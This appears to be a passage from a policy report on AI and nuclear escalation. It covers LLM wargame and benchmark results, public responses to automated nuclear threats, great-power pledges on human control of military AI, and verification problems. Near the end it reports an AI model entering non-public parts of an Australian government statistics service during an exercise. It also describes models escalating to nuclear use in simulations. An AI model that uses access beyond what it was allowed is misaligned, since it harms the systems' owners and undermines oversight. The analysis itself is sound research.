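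In one arms control scenario, a nuclear power has to decide whether to join a treaty banning nuclear tests. Health and environmental campaigners want it to join, but weapons officials warn that a ban would hold back its arsenal. Across all the arms control scenarios, the models advised against cooperation 60% of the time for the United States, 65% for Russia and 63% for China. The models differed widely. GLM advised against cooperation 77% of the time for the United States and more than 90% for Russia and China, while GPT-5.2 did so about half the time for all three. A model could also be cautious in a crisis and still oppose arms control. Claude, for example, seldom recommended nuclear threats but advised against cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

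The benchmark probably exaggerates the models' opposition to arms control. Every arms control question included an official's opinion, and in the test-ban scenario the official warned that rivals might gain an advantage. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Real negotiations are largely about conditions, such as how much inspectors may see. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether a model that declines half the time is more hawkish than a typical official.

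### What has held up since 2024

The 2026 studies support Rivera and colleagues' finding that models can escalate sharply and that some escalate much more than others. It is less clear whether escalation is predictable. Rivera and colleagues found no pattern, whereas Payne found that a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in a fairly regular way. The inconsistent answers in the benchmark suggest that a single run is still a poor guide to how a model will behave.

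Payne's results also weaken one reassuring interpretation of the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, that training a model on human ratings of its answers seems to encourage restraint. The model that escalated most in that study was the only one not trained this way. Payne thinks this training explains GPT-5.2's caution in open-ended games, but the model still reached the level of limited nuclear use in every game with a deadline.

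In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models tended to be more aggressive, but how aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's decisions directly or had the model write out the players' discussion first. Payne's study and the one by Jensen and colleagues did not include human players, so they don't test this comparison.

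### How people respond to automated threats

Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because only the other driver can still avoid the crash. A government might gain a similar advantage by putting a machine in charge of carrying out its nuclear threat.

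In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and on 117 members of Parliament. All read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to attack its forces with missiles or aircraft. They then read that President Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control over whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs read both.

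In the first group, people who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin kept control. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11% of the others. For the second group, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but they were not clearly less willing to defy it.

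The MPs put the chance of a strike at about 39% in both versions, but their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate in that version, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

A government could therefore gain something from automating a threat, but the evidence is weaker for politicians than for the public. The experiment also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in practice, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this to an enemy that could not inspect its software.

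### Drones and cyber weapons in war games

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had teams of national security professionals play nearly identical games in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a separate survey experiment. The result also fits the American response when Iran shot down a drone in 2019 and when a Russian fighter struck one in 2023.

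The games support the view that losing a drone is less likely to start a war than losing a crewed aircraft, but they don't show that drones make every crisis safer. Lin-Greenberg also argues that leaders may use force more often when no crew is at risk. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that some players preferred sending a crewed bomber to sending an uncrewed one because it showed they had "skin in the game". The article also asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond the same way.

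Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied cyberattacks on nuclear command in games with 580 players, including military officers, officials and academics. They varied whether a group had a cyber weapon that gave it a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command network, and whether its own network was vulnerable. Many groups that could attack the enemy's network did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such access launched a nuclear attack, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Some of those groups might have launched without the cyber weapon, so the range doesn't measure how much it increased the risk. Fear of a weakness in their own network did not give players an immediate reason to strike first, so confidence in a cyber weapon seems more dangerous than fear of one.

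### From playing a leader to advising one

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. As a leader in Payne's game, it reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher in nine of 14 games. As an adviser in the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers on escalation. The change in role alone cannot explain the difference, because Payne's game also had an opponent, a running score and sometimes a deadline. But the comparison shows that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

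The benchmark is closer to how governments are likely to use these models. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions, but analysts already ask them for help, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. A model's influence as an adviser depends on the person who reads its answer, and none of these experiments had officials make decisions with a model's help. Most officials would notice if a model recommended a nuclear strike, but they might not notice if its list of possible replies to a rival's arms control offer left out accepting it with conditions. Researchers could test how much a model influences officials by giving some of them its advice in a simulated crisis, and giving others in the same crisis a human analyst's advice or none.

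## What the powers have agreed about military AI, and whether it can be checked

No treaty limits how China, Russia and the United States may use AI in their armed forces. Their leaders have made a few promises about keeping people in control. Some are published, but outsiders know of others only through an official's interview or a newspaper's anonymous sources. An unpublished promise is weaker because a government can later deny it or dispute what it covered.

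### What the leaders have promised each other

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put this in writing only in their separate published accounts of the meeting, and they set up no way to check it. Both accounts also contain a less specific sentence about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

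In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI for the first time under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the two presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

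Both governments then published short statements. The American one, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese one promises the same two things but calls the subject AI. The difference may be only in wording, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. But the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's SI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That description could cover only large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and exclude the software that steers a naval drone.

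In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary did not list either subject. Washington's own enthusiasm is also uncertain. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

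The evidence for talks that included Russia is second-hand. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that China, Russia and the United States were trying to agree on restricting AI in nuclear arsenals before their presidents met in Shenzhen. Three other outlets relayed this article, so they do not confirm one another. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) says that the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda, leaving AI as a possible area of consensus. Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) quotes one of the newspaper's sources, who singled out the role of AI in nuclear command and control. According to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China objected.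 AI may have appealed to the negotiators partly because it was easier to discuss than warhead numbers.

The sources also mentioned a possible joint statement against nuclear war, and the three presidents did issue one on 19 November, which makes the rest of the newspaper's report more believable. But none of the declaration's four points, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), mentions AI. The negotiators may have failed to agree on AI, or left it for the dialogue on nuclear risks that the presidents promised.

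Trump and Xi also held their own meeting in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the same interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first promise is broader because it would cover a drone that picks its own target or a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, while the second would allow both as long as a person had ordered the operation.

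China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control", but neither government has released a text containing the promise Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen with Trump and probably did not invent the agreement. But he presented it as one of the trip's main achievements, which gave him a reason to make it sound firmer than it was.

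### Declarations and UN votes

The United States tried to set wider standards in 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version, from February, also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the version that other states joined in November.

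A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of the largest powers. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Supported the text | Supported the text | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Supported the text | Did not | Did not |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not | Did not | Did not |

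Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared ending up more restricted than their adversaries.

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved two resolutions on military AI, and the full Assembly adopted both the next month. One, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep human control over nuclear command and control, passed the committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The other, on continuing work towards rules for autonomous weapons, passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against both, and China voted against neither. The United States opposed the resolution on nuclear command even though it already had a policy of keeping a human in the loop, which shows that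 a government can accept a principle and still oppose an international resolution on it.

Detailed talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons that cause excessive harm. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text that almost all the others want. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of the main military powers, but it cannot make them comply.

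### Why AI is a difficult thing to limit

The technology itself is part of the difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how similarly the two versions are developed, how states deploy them and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on how many uses it has and how much each additional unit costs.

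A state needs closer monitoring to catch violations when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike. If the technology is also widely used, that monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who visits a factory to look for armed drones may also learn about unarmed military drones and the power systems of commercial ones. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations of these two conditions.

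| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, which states monitor with intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, for which states accept intrusive inspections | Worst prospects, or the "dead zone": drones and cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies and found that states had reached almost no agreements on those in the dead zone. AI seems to belong there. An insurer and a navy can use the same program to find ships in satellite images, and the navy can adapt it without building anything visible from space. Armed forces use AI to order spare parts as well as to choose targets, and businesses use it in most parts of the economy. Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing.

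But most military AI falls outside the cases Vaynman and Volpe studied. They excluded technologies that are only components of weapons or that improve weapons' performance. They say that no international agreement limits these technologies, so including them would have made the results look stronger, but that states may have had little to gain from such limits. The same could be true of AI. If the powers do not yet want limits, better monitoring will not produce an agreement.

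A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military rockets were hard to tell from civilian ones. By the 1970s civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while many military missiles sat in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this difference helped make limits possible, independently of improvements in satellites. Space technology, by contrast, became harder to limit as its uses multiplied.

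An agreement about one narrow use of AI might therefore work better than one about AI in general. Nuclear command is a good candidate because it involves few people and machines. But it is also nearly the worst place for inspections, since an inspector who learned how launch orders reach the missiles would know how to block those orders.

### Why human control is hard to verify

Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to argue that nuclear verification works because experts on both sides can check a physical measurement against an agreed standard. Nobody has a comparable measurement for how an AI system will behave. Some researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, but their methods do not yet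 give results that most experts would accept as proof.

A demonstration would help only briefly. If Russia showed American experts that a nuclear command system could not send an order until an officer turned a key, the experts would learn only that this version of the software required the key on that day. Technicians could change the software that night. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a program's contents and changes if anyone alters them, could show that the software was still the version the experts had seen. But the experts would need to return to the machine to check it, and they could not rule out a second machine elsewhere.

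A person may also be present without deciding much. An officer who approves 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has an average of two minutes for each. An observer could confirm that the officer approved every target, but not that the officer had considered the evidence.

Software also weakens the usual case for monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's model, described earlier, monitoring deters cheating because it may expose secret work before the work succeeds. If technicians need only one night, there is almost no time to catch them. Setting λ, the chance that one period of work succeeds, to 1 and ignoring the small cost of the work reduces the condition for a deal to

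S ≥ W − V.

The chance of detection no longer appears in the condition. A deal now holds only if the two states save at least as much by having it (S) as the cheater gains (W − V). In the earlier example, S was 1 and the gain from cheating was 4, so no amount of monitoring would help. If the gain were only 0.5, the deal would hold without monitoring.

Leaders may have little reason to break a promise never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because few of them want to give up that decision. A promise to have a person study every target in a conventional war is more tempting to break, because the side that broke it could strike faster and might win. This may be why governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear use than over weapons in general. A promise about nuclear use is still useful even if it cannot be checked, because officials who oppose automation can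 cite it against colleagues who propose it.

### What governments could check instead

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which make military activity easier to interpret without limiting it. The table compares several of these measures and the monitoring of computing power, which an agreement on limits might also need.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | What secrets it would cost |
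|---|---|---|
| Notice of tests | When and where an autonomous vehicle will operate, which ships or satellites can often confirm | Few: the location of the test and the pace of the programme |
| Exchange of doctrine | Which decisions each side says it reserves for people | Few if the text is general; detailed rules would show an enemy when a weapon will hold its fire |
| Markings or signals on autonomous craft | That nobody is aboard, and perhaps whether the craft is steering itself | The craft's position and mode of operation |
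| An incidents agreement | How a craft should behave near other vessels, and whether it did | Some recorded data after an accident |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Roughly how much computing power a country has, and where | Commercial secrets and the location of valuable targets |

Notice of tests would be the easiest to adopt, because it resembles the missile launch notices that the United States and Russia still exchange. It would also help prevent accidents, since a captain who knew a navy was testing autonomous boats nearby would have an innocent explanation for a boat's odd behaviour. An exchange of doctrine is harder to check, but American and Chinese officials could at least learn what the other side means by "human control", and whether "major military operation" covers a single strike.

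A light or radio signal could show approaching ships that a boat has no crew. A navy could switch the signal off or send a false one, although in peacetime other ships would sometimes detect this. The signal might also invite attacks, because governments seem more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed vessel. The signal would be most useful for civilian traffic and least useful between two navies looking for a low-risk way to harass each other.

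In 2021 two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972. It would avoid much of the verification problem because its rules would apply to a craft's behaviour, which can be checked without inspecting its software. If a rule required an autonomous boat to stay 500 metres from other vessels, a patrol boat's radar could show whether it had complied. But an enemy who knew the boat would always turn away at 500 metres could herd it off course. Navies could accept that risk in peacetime and drop the rule in war.

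Chips and data centres are physical objects, so monitoring them looks more like traditional verification. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each needing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts. Satellites could find a site of that size from its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but their images would not show whether its computers were training a chatbot or searching for missile launchers. A computer that steers a boat might need less power than a kettle, so it would be much harder to find. Monitoring would reveal more about a country's ability to develop the largest models than about the weapons it had deployed.

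China would also object that a shared count of chips would help the United States enforce its limits on which advanced chips China can buy. In November 2026, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around those limits by renting computing power abroad. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting cooperation with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

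### When an autonomous vessel rams a patrol boat

Suppose an American uncrewed vessel following a Chinese coastguard patrol boat in the South China Sea suddenly speeds up and rams it, injuring two of the crew. At first, neither side may know whether the collision was an attack or an accident.

The fastest useful call would go from the American command responsible for the vessel to the Chinese command responsible for nearby ships, since officers there can order crews to hold their fire. The two militaries have telephone links for such calls, but China has often not answered. The new AI channel might instead connect the officials who discuss AI under the trade consultations, who would have to find the right naval officers before they could do anything.

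The United States should send its first message before it can explain the cause. It could confirm that the vessel was American, say that it carried no explosives and report that it had ordered every similar vessel in the area to stop. Chinese ships could check within minutes whether those vessels had stopped. If the Americans had lost control of the vessel, they would also have to say whether China could board it or tow it away. Permission would be a concession, because Chinese engineers could then study the vessel. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it only five days later, after American protests.

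Evidence of a malfunction would take longer to produce. The most useful records would be the orders sent to the vessel and its radar and camera data from the minutes before the collision. Engineers could feed that data into a copy of the software and see whether it steered the vessel into the boat again. The United States might show China the result but would be very reluctant to hand over the copy, which could reveal the range of the vessel's sensors and how to deceive them. China could also suspect that the Americans had edited the records. While its vessels were at sea, a navy could reduce that suspicion by giving a neutral country a digital fingerprint of each hour's records. The fingerprint would expose later changes but could not prove that the original records were complete.

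The vessel's reliability also affects whether China should believe the explanation. If such vessels pass close to Chinese boats 10,000 times a year, and one pass in 5,000 ends in an accidental collision, there will be two accidents a year. If China also thinks the United States would order a ramming once every four years, it should put the chance that this collision was an accident at

2 ÷ (2 + 0.25) = 0.89.

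If only one pass in 100,000 ended in an accident, the chance would fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.25), or 0.29. Safer vessels would cause fewer crises, but each claim of a malfunction would be harder to believe. A navy with unreliable vessels would have a more believable excuse, but it would have to admit how often its vessels fail in order to use it.

The September agreement settles very little of this. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The published texts also leave open whether the channel covers military systems, whether messages must arrive by a deadline, and whether the sender must supply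 evidence. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication could cover a collision at sea, but then the two governments would have to decide which channel to use first.

The AI channel may be better suited to incidents on computer networks. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an American cyberattack. A quick message identifying the model, the exercise and the times of access would have given Chinese engineers facts to check against their own records. It would also have shown them how an American company tests its models, so even in this simpler case Washington would have had to decide how much to reveal.
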